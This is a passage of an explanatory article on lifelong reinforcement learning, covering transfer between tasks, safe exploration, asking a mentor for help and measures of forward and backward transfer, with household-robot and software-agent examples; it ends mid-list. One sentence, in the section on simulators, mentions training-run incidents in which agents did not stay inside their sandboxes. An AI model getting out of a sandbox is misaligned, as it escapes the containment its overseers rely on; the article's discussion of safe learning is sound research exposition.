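# Transfer Between Tasks and Safe Performance During Learning in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agents

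## Basic notions of learning agents with many tasks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a robot or program that acts on its surroundings, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Most reinforcement learning methods teach an agent a single skill. In lifelong reinforcement learning, also known as continual reinforcement learning, an agent learns a long sequence of tasks while keeping and reusing what it learned before. Researchers commonly want such an agent to show beneficial transfer and safe performance during learning. Transfer is the effect, good or bad, that learning earlier tasks has on how the agent learns or performs another. Safe performance during learning means that the agent meets a stated standard of behaviour throughout training, including the early part when it knows little.

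### A robot that clears a table

Suppose a one-armed household robot has to learn to clear the table after dinner. The *state* at each moment includes where the arm is, where the plates and cups are, and what the gripper holds. The robot chooses an *action*, such as closing the gripper or carrying a cup to the sink. The state then changes, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule its designers wrote, such as 1 for every cup that reaches the sink. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

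The usual mathematical model of such a task is a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; these probabilities are the dynamics of the task. R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Robots can seldom observe the whole state (a camera cannot show whether an opaque mug is full), so their tasks are often modeled as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent receives observations that give only part of the state.

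The last symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number at least 0 and less than 1 that makes later reward count for less. The robot tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for its next action and r₁ the reward for the one after. The *value function* V(s) of a policy is this expected sum for a robot that starts in state s and follows the policy from there. The rewards after the first step form the same kind of sum, starting from the next state s′ and multiplied by γ, so V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where r is the first reward and E stands for the expected value. Many learning algorithms use this equation to correct their estimates one step at a time.

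Suppose four cups remain, γ is 0.9, and a trip to the sink takes one step. Carrying the cups one by one is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. Carrying all four in a stack is worth 4 if the stack holds. If it falls one time in ten, and the designers subtract 1 point for a fall, the stack is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5. The best policy is then to stack the cups, even though they will fall one time in ten. If the designers subtract 20 points, the stack is worth only 1.6, and the robot does better to carry the cups one by one. The robot's caution thus depends on how well someone guessed the penalty, which is one reason some researchers keep breakages out of the reward and record them as a separate quantity with its own limit (a constrained Markov decision process).

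The robot does not know at first that stacks fall one time in ten. It has to find out by *exploration*, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. With a fall rate of one in ten, the first fall comes on average with the tenth stack, and a decent estimate of the rate takes several falls. This is a practical problem for physical robots. Isele (2018) points out in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning On Mobile Robots* that repeated trials can damage the robot and that unrestricted exploration often carries safety risks.

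### A software agent, and what makes two tasks different

The other recurring example is a program that handles accounts, files and web services for its user. It pays invoices, files documents and cancels subscriptions. Its state includes the mailbox, the folders and the remote services' records, much of which the agent cannot see and other people can change. An action is a click, a command or a request to a web service. The reward may come from an automatic check that the invoice went through, or from the user's rating. In current systems the policy is usually a large language model, which takes a text description of the situation and produces the next action as text. This agent does not break objects when it explores, but it can make mistakes that are about as hard to undo, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

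A *task* is one decision problem for the agent, with its own dynamics, reward and, in some cases, safety limits. Two tasks can differ in any of the following ways.

| What changes | Household robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Set the table instead of clearing it | Dispute an invoice instead of paying it |
| Dynamics | Wet glasses slip out of a grip that holds dry ones | The bank's site now ends a session after one idle minute |
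| Surroundings | Another family's kitchen, with the sink behind a door | Another employer's folders and services |
| Safety limits | A toddler is in the room, so the arm must stay below a set speed | The agent may spend at most 50 euros without asking |

In terms of the tuple, a new goal changes R, new dynamics change P, and new surroundings change the states that the agent meets. The tuple does not include the safety limit. When a toddler is in the room, the table, the cups and the reward are the same as the night before, so the old policy would still earn full reward. An agent that compared tasks only by their rewards and dynamics would treat the two situations as the same task and reuse a policy that the new safety limit forbids.

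### Training on more than one task

Researchers have several overlapping terms for learning across tasks. The settings these terms describe differ in when the tasks arrive and which tasks count in the evaluation.

In multi-task learning, the agent trains on several tasks together. The robot practises clearing, setting and wiping tables in the same period, using one policy for all three. Its designers test it on those same tasks and add no new ones later.

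Transfer learning goes from a source task to a target task. For example, a robot might learn to clear the table in a test kitchen and then start work in a customer's kitchen. Only performance on the target task matters, so the robot need not be able to work in the test kitchen afterwards.

Meta-learning trains an agent to learn new tasks quickly. For example, a robot might practise in a hundred kitchens, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the robot according to how well it performed *after a few trials* there. The trained robot may perform poorly when it first enters a kitchen but well after ten minutes. An agent in ordinary transfer learning may also learn its next task faster, but meta-learning optimises for that speed directly.

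In lifelong learning, an agent learns tasks in sequence and must remain able to do all of them. For example, a robot that learns to clear tables in spring and to load the dishwasher in summer should still be able to do both in autumn. The agent needs to transfer what it has learned to each new task, and it also has to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a later task causes it to lose competence on an earlier one.

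A paper's label doesn't reliably indicate which of these it studies. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) observe that work in the spirit of continual learning has often been called "lifelong" or "never-ending" learning, and that it is closely tied to transfer learning and meta-learning. They also argue that the field lacked a clean, general definition of the problem it studies, and they provide one.

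### Learning that never stops

Informally, Abel and colleagues call a reinforcement learning problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. The main task in making this precise is to define what it means for an agent to stop learning.

The definition starts with histories, the possible sequences of actions and observations. An agent is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each action, so an agent here is a policy that may depend on the whole past. The designer picks a *basis*, a set of fixed behaviours. For a neural network of a given size, the basis could be all possible settings of its weights. A *learning rule* selects one element of the basis for each history, as gradient descent does when it adjusts the weights after each batch of experience. The basis *generates* an agent if some learning rule can reproduce everything the agent does by switching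 among the elements. The agent *sometimes reaches* the basis if there is at least one history that can really occur after which it behaves like a single element forever. If there is no such history, it *never reaches* the basis. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), which builds on the definition, says that an agent stops learning when it permanently adopts one of the fixed behaviours.

A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates and that never reaches the basis. A continual reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment, a performance measure, a set of available agents and a basis, in which *every* best-performing agent in the set is a continual learning agent.

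Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world made of ten Markov decision processes that share their states and actions. At each step there is a probability of 0.001 that the environment switches to a different one, in which the walls and the rewarding squares have changed. The agent sees where it is on the grid but not which of the ten is active. Two agents learn by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

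Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and what the agent has just experienced, where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The step size α is the fraction of that gap that the agent closes. One agent kept α at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero, as is standard for a problem with a fixed solution. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues describe as unsurprising. Both agents used ε-greedy exploration with ε at 0.15 throughout. That much random action is tolerable in a grid world, but a kitchen robot that made 15 per cent of its choices at random for the rest of its working life would be unacceptable in a home.

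A long sequence of tasks does not make a problem continual in this sense. If one fixed policy does best across all the kitchens the robot will ever visit, the best agent can find that policy and stop learning. The definition also depends awkwardly on the choice of basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, any continual problem ceases to be one under some other basis. In the grid world, for example, if the basis included a policy with enough memory to work out which of the ten grids was active and act accordingly, the agent might never need another policy. They reply that any definition involving "learning" and "convergence" needs some reference object, and that in practice memory and computing power determine which basis is sensible. This seems fair, though it leaves real cases open. A software agent with frozen weights that keeps notes from one job to the next has stopped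 learning if the basis is the set of possible weights, but not if the basis contains only behaviours that ignore the notes.

The definition does not include the two demands at the start of this section, that an agent keep old skills and behave acceptably while it learns, so these have to be added as further requirements. "Best" refers to a summary of future reward, and one of the summaries that Abel and colleagues offer is the long-run average. A year of broken cups does not change that average, provided that it does not reduce the reward the agent can get later. The agent also does not have to remember an old task unless the task returns and yields reward. *Ergodic Risk Measures* makes a related point, that performance in this definition is the risk-neutral case of a broader family of assessments.

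### Training before release and learning in use

An agent can learn before release or in use. Before release, a robot practises in a simulator or a laboratory, and its makers then fix the policy so that it no longer learns once the customer has it. When an agent learns in use, its policy keeps changing while it works in the customer's kitchen or on the user's accounts. This difference determines who bears the consequences of mistakes made during exploration. If a robot knocks over a stack of cups in a simulator, the mistake wastes some computing time.

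*Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, calls the first arrangement "train-then-fix" and argues against it for deployments in which the agent still gets usable feedback on its performance. The paper argues that no policy the agent can reach in such a deployment stays optimal forever, so the best agent, by the definition of Abel and colleagues, keeps searching. Train-then-fix breaks the deployment into a series of separate problems, each with an end. The remedy can be a small engineering change. One example in *Position* is the IDBD method, which learns the step size along with everything else, so the step size never converges to zero and the agent never settles on one setting of its weights.

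That argument concerns performance, not whether a robot *should* explore among people. A maker may reasonably fix the policy before release so that testers can examine one that does not change. But a fixed policy will drop the first wet glass it handles and keep dropping them, because it cannot learn from the failure.

### Early work on both concerns

Both concerns are older than the current methods. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993) warned that an agent that explores while it operates can perform unacceptably badly, sometimes with catastrophic results. They used domain knowledge to choose the actions from which the agent built its policy, which reduced failures during exploration.

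Lifelong learning entered robotics at about the same time. In *Lifelong Robot Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1995) wrote that research on robot control had mostly studied single tasks in isolation, whereas a robot that meets many tasks over its lifetime can carry knowledge between them. They proposed that the robot learn what stays constant across its tasks and surroundings and use this to guide its generalisation on each new task, so that it needs fewer real-world experiments. They evaluated two such approaches on a HERO-2000 mobile robot, which had to navigate unknown indoor environments and to find and fetch an object. They claimed that transfer is essential if robots are to learn in complex settings within moderate time, but this claim did not address safety. Abel and colleagues trace the continual version of the reinforcement learning problem to a thesis by Mark Ring.

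In March 2002, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium called "Safe Learning Agents", one of nine in the spring series it ran with Stanford University's computer science department. The table of contents of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* lists ten papers, on subjects as varied as driver assistance in cars, "User-Agent Value Alignment" and learning in mission-critical domains. One title is a question about whether inductive learning algorithms are safe in a continuous learning environment, and another is "Safe Learning Agents? Logic-Based Agents!"

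*Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), published in December, gives a longer account of the method presented earlier in the opening paper on the list. The agent learns when to switch among a few controllers instead of choosing raw movements. Engineers design these controllers beforehand using a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the state, such as the energy of a pendulum, that shows whether the system is heading where it should. Any order of switching is safe and meets a basic standard of performance, so the agent can explore freely from the start with virtually any learning algorithm. However, somebody must know the system well enough to find such a function, which is feasible for a pendulum and much harder for a cluttered kitchen.

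Of the symposium papers edited by Mike Barley and Hans Guesgen, *What Monkeys See and Don't Do* (2002) comes nearest to connecting transfer with safety. In it, Bryson and Hauser state that "safe" and "adaptive" are generally in opposition, because behaviour that can change is less reliable than behaviour that cannot. They describe a task in which food sits in a transparent box that is open on one side only. Some adult primates repeatedly reach straight for the food and hit the clear wall. Mature cotton-top tamarins learn to go round to the opening if they have first practised on an opaque box, so practice on the earlier task spares them repeated failures on the later one. The example fits poorly with the claimed opposition between safety and adaptability, since an animal that hits the same wall every time is reliable but not safe. The paper summarises a research proposal and reports no results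 from artificial agents, but Bryson and Hauser expected that such agents, like the monkeys, would sometimes forgo a useful behaviour to stay safe.

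## Why such agents are said to need both transfer and safe learning

When Thrun and Mitchell called transfer essential, their concern was training time. Their reasoning also supports safe performance during learning once one adds that some of a robot's mistakes do damage. The combined argument has four steps:

1. The agent will meet more tasks than its makers can prepare it for.
2. Learning every task from scratch takes too many trials.
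3. Some of those trials happen where mistakes do harm.
4. The agent therefore has to reuse what it learned on earlier tasks, and its conduct while learning counts as well as the final result.

Makers have ways round each step, and how much of the argument survives depends on how well those work.

### More tasks than the makers can prepare for

An engineer who writes a robot's controller by hand has to know the robot, its surroundings and its task. Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, pointed out that some of this knowledge, such as the layout of the rooms or the task the owner will set, may be unavailable when the robot is designed.

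Ordinary chores vary more than one might expect. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, take the example of putting a box of sugar in the pantry. The robot may first have to rearrange a shelf, and it must not put anything down in front of the pantry door before opening it. They write the makers' problem as choosing the policy π that maximises

Σ V(π, w) P(w), summed over all possible worlds w.

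A world w includes a state, an objective for the robot and the laws by which things move. P(w) is the probability that the robot will encounter w, and V(π, w) is the value of what the policy π does there. The makers can prepare the robot only to the extent that they know P(w).

Isele gives the example of NASA's Spirit rover, which got stuck in soft soil on Mars in 2009. Its programmers did not know enough to design a manoeuvre to free it. Isele suggests that a rover able to learn how its movements affected different soils might have avoided getting stuck or freed itself. That seems plausible, but such a rover would have been experimenting in a place where one bad trial could end the mission.

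*Embodied lifelong learning for decision making* (Mendez Mendez, 2023), a post from MIT's Learning and Intelligent Systems group, gives two replies to the usual objection to the first step, which is that makers can train a policy on so many situations that little in a new kitchen is unfamiliar, and then freeze it. The first is that the world keeps changing after the training data ends, as people replace appliances and change their minds about how they want things done, and the robot's motors wear out. The second is that even in an unchanging world, a pre-trained model would make mistakes that feedback after release could correct.

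The second reply is weaker now than when Mendez Mendez supported it with the failures of GPT-4, because Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, has since run a frozen policy in homes new to the robot. The first reply holds up better, but its strength depends on how often the maker releases a new version. If a company retrains its policy every month on data from all its robots, they need to learn on the job only for things that cannot wait a month, such as a newly delivered dishwasher, or that occur in only one home.

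### The number of trials

Robots are slow, and Thrun observed that the time needed for real-world experiments had often kept machine learning from succeeding in robotics. He also observed that a robot needs more training data when the task is more complex or when it knows less beforehand. A robot that faces many tasks can spread the training time and data across them, because the tasks share the same body and often the same building. *Is Learning the n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning the First?* compares this to a person learning to drive, who already has years of practice with basic motor skills, traffic and language. The same paper adds that transfer seems to matter most when training data is scarce.

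Thrun tested the idea on Xavier, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University that had to reach a marked spot in a laboratory. Every three seconds Xavier chose one of seven movements. It received +100 for stopping at the marker and −100 for losing sight of it. Thrun had already trained a neural network for each movement to predict the next sensor readings. These networks describe the robot and its surroundings, so they remain useful when the task changes. After each attempt, the learning program used them to work out how the value of a movement would change if each sensor reading were slightly different. Each attempt therefore taught Xavier something about nearby situations it had not visited. The program gave this extra information less weight where the networks had predicted badly.

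Xavier learned to reach a fixed target in fewer than 19 attempts with the networks, compared with 24 without them. When the target could be anywhere, it needed 25 attempts with the networks and 35 without. Learning took under ten minutes of operation. The networks made a much larger difference when Thrun moved the target after training or blocked the path with obstacles that Xavier had never encountered. Xavier succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the networks but consistently failed without them.

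This supports the second step less strongly than the word "essential" suggests. The networks saved roughly five to ten attempts per task, but they were trained on data from some 700. Thrun obtained almost all of that data as a by-product of other experiments. Had he collected it only for this purpose, saving ten attempts per task would have taken 70 tasks to make up for the attempts used in training. He also acknowledged that he had not yet studied control across multiple tasks in practice. Xavier did not have to learn to avoid collisions, because a routine written in advance slowed or turned the robot whenever something blocked its way, whatever movement it had chosen.

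### Learning reusable parts

One could dispute the second step by denying that a robot has to learn whole tasks. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez want engineers to divide the robot's software into modules that it can learn separately and recombine. The robot would learn general modules "in the factory", from simulation and large data sets, and then adapt to its particular home "on the job", through instruction, demonstration and exploration. They say that training several small modules can take exponentially less data than training one large one. For example, with ten kinds of object, ten kinds of grip and ten destinations, a robot would have to learn 30 parts if it learned them separately, instead of 1,000 combinations.

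The saving depends on the parts being independent, and Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez explain why they often aren't in manipulation. A robot may need a wheelbarrow to move a heavy object, and the wheelbarrow then restricts its route. In their design, the robot therefore plans when it acts, searching for a combination of modules that satisfies every constraint. This takes more computation than running a policy learned in advance, although the robot can store its solutions to common problems. Mendez Mendez concedes that where data is plentiful, a single network trained to turn camera input into motor commands often produces better behaviour.

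An agent that learns in parts still transfers knowledge between tasks, but in smaller units. In Mendez Mendez's example, a robot that washes dishes and sets tables can train one plate detector on data from both chores. An article on Robohub describes ReLMM, a system for training a mobile cleaning robot on the job in different rooms. The robot prioritizes grasping, a skill it can reuse, before it learns to navigate.

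Building agents from modules does help with safety. Mendez Mendez suggests that people write the safety-critical modules, such as obstacle avoidance, and let the robot learn the rest. Thrun did this with Xavier, and it works for hazards that somebody foresaw. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of research questions, considers it unlikely that designers can hard-code against every possible failure. This is the first step of the argument applied to dangers. Sharing modules between tasks also spreads their faults. If the plate detector mistakes a hot pan lid for a plate, the robot will make the same mistake in every chore that uses the detector.

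### Where the mistakes happen

The third step rests on the risks of exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that a bad choice may destroy the agent or trap it in a state that it cannot leave. An ε-greedy agent explores by choosing random actions, with no attempt to avoid dangerous ones. A more sophisticated explorer that follows one plan for a long time could do more damage, since a coherent bad plan may be more insidious than a few random moves. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) notes that a helicopter controller learning by ε-greedy exploration might crash constantly. Without prior knowledge, the controller has to enter a bad state before it can label it as bad.

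Letting the agent make its mistakes in a simulator or a laboratory works well for some skills. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez acknowledge that policies learned in simulation or from recorded demonstrations substantially outperform more heavily engineered ones at walking and dexterous handling. They doubt that the approach extends to general household work, because the simulator would have to cover all the worlds the robot might enter, so its makers would need to know P(w). Kaelbling (2020) goes further in *The foundation of efficient robot learning*, arguing that a general-purpose robot can get the data it needs only by acting in a variety of real environments, and that this data is costly to collect. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, likewise argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations its laboratory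 did not contain, where learned models often behave unpredictably.

These replies show that practice in a simulator leaves some learning undone, but not how much. Each hazard the simulator includes is one fewer for the agent to discover in a real kitchen. Incidents in training runs have shown that sandboxes, which are environments closed off from real systems, do not always stay closed. This weakens the objection for software agents, even though a copy of a mailbox can behave almost exactly like a real one.

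A paper at AAAI's 2002 symposium on safe learning agents dealt with another limit of sandboxes. It started from the premise that people expect an agent, after learning, to still solve every problem it could solve before. The sandbox learning protocol was meant to meet this expectation, but it does not suit an agent that has to apply what it learns almost at once. For such agents, the paper described an incremental protocol and tested it on Blackbox, a planning program that had done well in competitions and had since gained a component that learns rules for guiding its search. Blackbox solved markedly fewer problems under the incremental protocol.

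The Blackbox result suggests that new learning can damage competence an agent already had, which matters for an agent that learns while in use. Blackbox is a planner, so its failure to solve a problem harms no one. The result also comes from one program with one learning component, so we can't infer from it how common such damage is.

### Counting the harmful trials

Suppose a household robot will learn 200 tasks over its working life (the numbers here are invented). Learning each task from scratch takes 500 trials, and 2 per cent of trials do some harm. With good transfer, each task takes 50 trials.

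| Case | Calculation | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learns every task from scratch | 200 × 500 × 0.02 | 2,000 |
| Transfer shortens every task to 50 trials | 200 × 50 × 0.02 | 200 |
| As above, but the robot misjudges 10 tasks and does harm in half its trials on them | 190 × 50 × 0.02 + 10 × 50 × 0.5 | 440 |

The ten misjudged tasks are a twentieth of the total but account for 250 of the 440 harmful events. Transfer still causes far fewer harmful events than learning from scratch, and the robot would have to misjudge 75 of the 200 tasks before that advantage disappeared. But this count treats all events as equally harmful. If the misjudged tasks involve a stove or a child, the 440 events may do more harm than 2,000 broken cups.

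The example also assumes that harm is spread evenly over the trials, but in practice an agent is likely to do most of its damage at the start. In the first row, each task produces ten harmful events. If all ten happen in the first 50 trials, cutting the other 450 prevents none of them. Isele found a version of this problem when he applied PG-ELLA, a lifelong learning method, to mobile robots. PG-ELLA reduced the number of trials, but it refined policies that had started from random settings, so the remaining training was concentrated on the more dangerous trials. He therefore predicted a good starting policy for each new task, so that the robot would behave reasonably from its first attempt.

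A robot could also reach the total of 200 harmful events without transfer, by learning every task from scratch in 500 trials but so carefully that only 0.2 per cent of them do harm. However, its maker can't simply choose caution instead of transfer, because a cautious agent needs some way to tell which actions call for caution.

### Two actions that look the same

Suppose a software agent is using a new employer's invoicing service for the first time. It sees two buttons and has no knowledge that would help it tell them apart. One files the invoice, and the other irreversibly sends the money to an old account. The agent can press one without knowing what it does, or press neither and leave the invoice unfiled. A better learning algorithm will not help, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it presses a button.

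Plaut and colleagues call the general form of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions. An agent that faces ten independent choices of this kind at even odds gets through all of them unharmed with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting through all ten, it would need to be right about 99 per cent of the time on each. With one such choice in each of 200 tasks, it would need to be right about 99.95 per cent of the time to have the same chance.

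*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concerns agents that must approach the best possible behaviour in every environment they might be in. Such agents cannot refuse to explore, and if a fatal action always remains within reach, exploring eventually destroys or incapacitates them. The paper describes itself as something like a fundamental negative result for safe exploration, and concludes that researchers need to say more precisely what they want from a safe agent.

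García and Fernández describe how refusing risky actions limits what an agent can learn. Their method starts from a safe but imperfect policy and adds small random variations to its actions. In their helicopter task, an agent that adds no variation never crashes, but it also never finds a better way to fly. More variation brings more discoveries and more risk. When the agent detects an unfamiliar situation, it returns to the original policy. The method needs that policy from the outset, and García and Fernández argue that an agent in a high-risk setting cannot avoid harm without some prior knowledge of the task.

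*Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, agrees that prior knowledge is arguably the most effective route to safe exploration, and that without perfect knowledge some violations during training are inevitable. It adds that such knowledge is often specific to one task and not always available. An agent can get some of it from earlier tasks. If the software agent has worked with other invoicing services, it may have learned that buttons with a certain icon move money, so it can tell the two buttons apart when a new learner could not. The two requirements are connected because an agent can learn from earlier tasks which actions it should not try.

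An experiment in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) indicates that the quality of an agent's prior knowledge matters. The agent starts with beliefs about where each action leads and rejects any action whose expected risk exceeds a set limit. With overly pessimistic beliefs, it never tested some actions that might have been the best ones. With accurate beliefs and a limit of 0.0033, it almost never entered an unsafe state and approached the best policy faster than in any other setup. But the experimenters supplied these beliefs, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could learn them from earlier tasks. Earlier tasks can also mislead an agent. If the new service uses the familiar icon for the harmless button, the experienced agent will confidently press the wrong one, whereas a beginner would have an even chance of choosing correctly.

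### Asking a person first

A person who knows the invoicing service could settle the matter quickly, so perhaps the agent should ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when asking is enough. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. Let μₜ be the probability that step t passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through T steps without a catastrophe is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. As T grows, the agent should become nearly as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks should fall towards zero.

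Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The agent can safely ask less and less often if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. This holds if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner. Finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement on the complexity of the class, is also enough if the inputs do not cluster too heavily in any small region.

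Both cases also need an assumption called local generalization:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. If the agent is in x but uses the answer it got in situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two. The agent relies on this transfer between situations to stop asking questions. An agent with a human mentor therefore still needs transfer, unless the mentor is willing to answer questions indefinitely.

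Plaut and colleagues later extended the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in surroundings where it cannot undo its errors or start again. The agent's total shortfall against the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero, though perhaps very slowly. The bound on the total grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions used to describe a situation. Halving the average shortfall that the bound allows takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. Real agents may do much better than this worst-case bound, but a household can take little assurance from it about the robot's first year.

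The agent must also know when to ask for help. It asks when a situation seems far from any it already has an answer for, so its decision depends on how it measures distance. Two camera images of the same kitchen may differ in only a few hundred pixels, even if one shows a toddler half hidden behind a chair. An agent that compares images pixel by pixel would treat the image with the toddler as familiar and carry on without asking.

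## What transfer between tasks is and how it is done

An agent with a mentor can reuse an old answer that fits a new situation instead of asking again. Transfer between tasks reuses larger pieces of knowledge, such as a policy, a value function or stored experience. To test whether this helps, researchers compare the learning curves on the new task of an agent trained on earlier tasks and an agent that started from scratch.

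### Measuring transfer

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes five ways to compare the learning curves of an agent that uses transfer and one that starts from scratch. The *jumpstart* is the difference in their performance before either has practised the new task. *Time to threshold* is the amount of practice an agent needs to reach a chosen level of performance. *Asymptotic performance* is the agent's final level of performance. *Total reward* is the area under the curve, and the *transfer ratio* is the gain in total reward from transfer divided by the total reward of the agent that started from scratch.

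These measures can disagree about the same pair of curves. In an invented example, two robots learn to load a dishwasher, placing one dish per trial and earning 1 point if it is in the right place. The experienced robot has already learned to clear tables. It places 40 per cent of dishes correctly at first and improves steadily to 70 per cent by trial 30, where it stays because its grip suits an open table better than a narrow rack. The beginner starts at zero and improves steadily to 90 per cent by trial 90, where it stays.

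| Measure | Experienced robot | Beginner | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial performance | 40% | 0% | Experienced |
| Trials needed to reach 60% | 20 | 60 | Experienced |
| Trials needed to reach 80% | Never | 80 | Beginner |
| Final performance | 70% | 90% | Beginner |
| Total reward after 100 trials | 65.5 | 49.5 | Experienced |
| Total reward after 300 trials | 205.5 | 229.5 | Beginner |

The two robots have equal total reward at trial 180, so which one has the higher total depends on when the experimenter stops. The transfer ratio also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. After 100 trials, the ratio is 16/49.5, or about 0.32. If the designers gave both robots an extra point per trial, it would fall to 0.11, although neither robot would behave differently. Taylor and Stone conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend using several.

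Bossens and Sobey (2022), in *Lifetime Policy Reuse and the Importance of Task Capacity*, prefer the average reward across all the time an agent has spent on a task. An agent with a large jumpstart may stagnate afterwards, and an agent's final performance is unknown while it is still learning.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count the practice on earlier tasks. Taylor and Stone found that most methods in their survey left it out. As with the data that trained Xavier's networks, leaving it out is reasonable only if the earlier practice would have happened anyway. All five measures are computed from reward, so a plate in the wrong slot and a plate smashed on the floor count the same unless their rewards differ.

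### Forward, backward and harmful transfer

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier tasks on a later one, and *backward transfer* is the effect of a later task on an earlier one. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a paper on training large pretrained robot policies on one task after another, records both in a matrix of success rates. After each task, the experimenters test the policy on every task in the sequence. The matrix for a robot with three chores might look like this (again with invented numbers):

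| Training so far | Clearing | Loading | Wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Clearing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clearing, then loading | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Learning to clear raised the robot's success at loading from 0.1 to 0.4 before it had practised loading, which is positive forward transfer. Learning to load then lowered its success at clearing from 0.9 to 0.6, which is negative backward transfer, or forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* cautions that task order strongly influences measured forward transfer.

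Transfer is *harmful* when the agent does worse on a task than it would have by learning that task from scratch. The matrix doesn't show whether transfer to wiping is harmful. The robot's success at wiping fell from 0.3 to 0.2 before it practised wiping, but it might still learn to wipe faster than a robot with no earlier training. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) uses "forward transfer" for this second effect, meaning how much past experience helps the agent learn a task from a fixed amount of new data. No standard measure in continual learning gives this directly. Two papers can report opposite signs for forward transfer without contradicting each other, because they may be measuring different effects.

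"Negative transfer", the usual name for harmful transfer, is also ambiguous. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes that its meaning varies between fields, and that in continual learning it covers both old knowledge interfering with a new task and new learning erasing knowledge of an old task.

Comparing performance only at the end of training can also miss a temporary drop, which matters if people rely on the robot while it learns. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) therefore adds a measure called Worst Transfer, which compares performance on a task just before training on another task with its lowest point during that training. If success at clearing the table falls from 0.9 to 0.2 while the robot learns to load and then recovers to 0.85, the loss at the end is only 0.05, but the worst loss is 0.7.

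### Starting from an earlier policy or value function

The simplest method is to copy the old policy or value function and continue training it on the new task. With neural networks this is called fine-tuning, and the new network starts with the old weights instead of random ones.

An agent that has solved many tasks needs a way to combine them into one starting point. *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Jinnai et al., 2018) considers which single policy would do best on a randomly drawn task if the agent could not learn any further. When tasks differ only in their rewards, it is the best policy for the average reward. Its expected value is at least P(M) × V\*(M) for every task M, where P(M) is the probability of drawing the task and V\*(M) is the best value achievable on it. This guarantee is weak when there are many tasks. With a dozen equally likely tasks,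 the guaranteed expected value is only a twelfth of the best value achievable on any one of them.

In an experiment in the same paper, the agent starts at the centre of a grid with twelve hallways, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The policy for the average task always goes down the same hallway, so it finds the goal one time in twelve. A second policy chooses each action with a probability equal to the share of tasks in which that action is best. Halfway down a hallway, it turns back with a probability of 11/12, because the goal is usually in another hallway. After 60 steps, both policies had earned less reward than an agent that moved at random.

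A learning agent can recover from a poor start if it gets varied experience, but an inherited policy may prevent that. Abel and colleagues therefore warn against reusing the best fixed policy unchanged in an agent that has to explore.

### Reusing stored experience

Copied weights may leave out details of past experience that would help with a later task. Xie and Finn (2021), in *Lifelong Robotic Reinforcement Learning by Retaining Experiences*, keep the experience itself, as a record of each state, the action taken, the next state and the reward. Their method works as follows:

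1. The robot learns its first task from scratch and saves every record.
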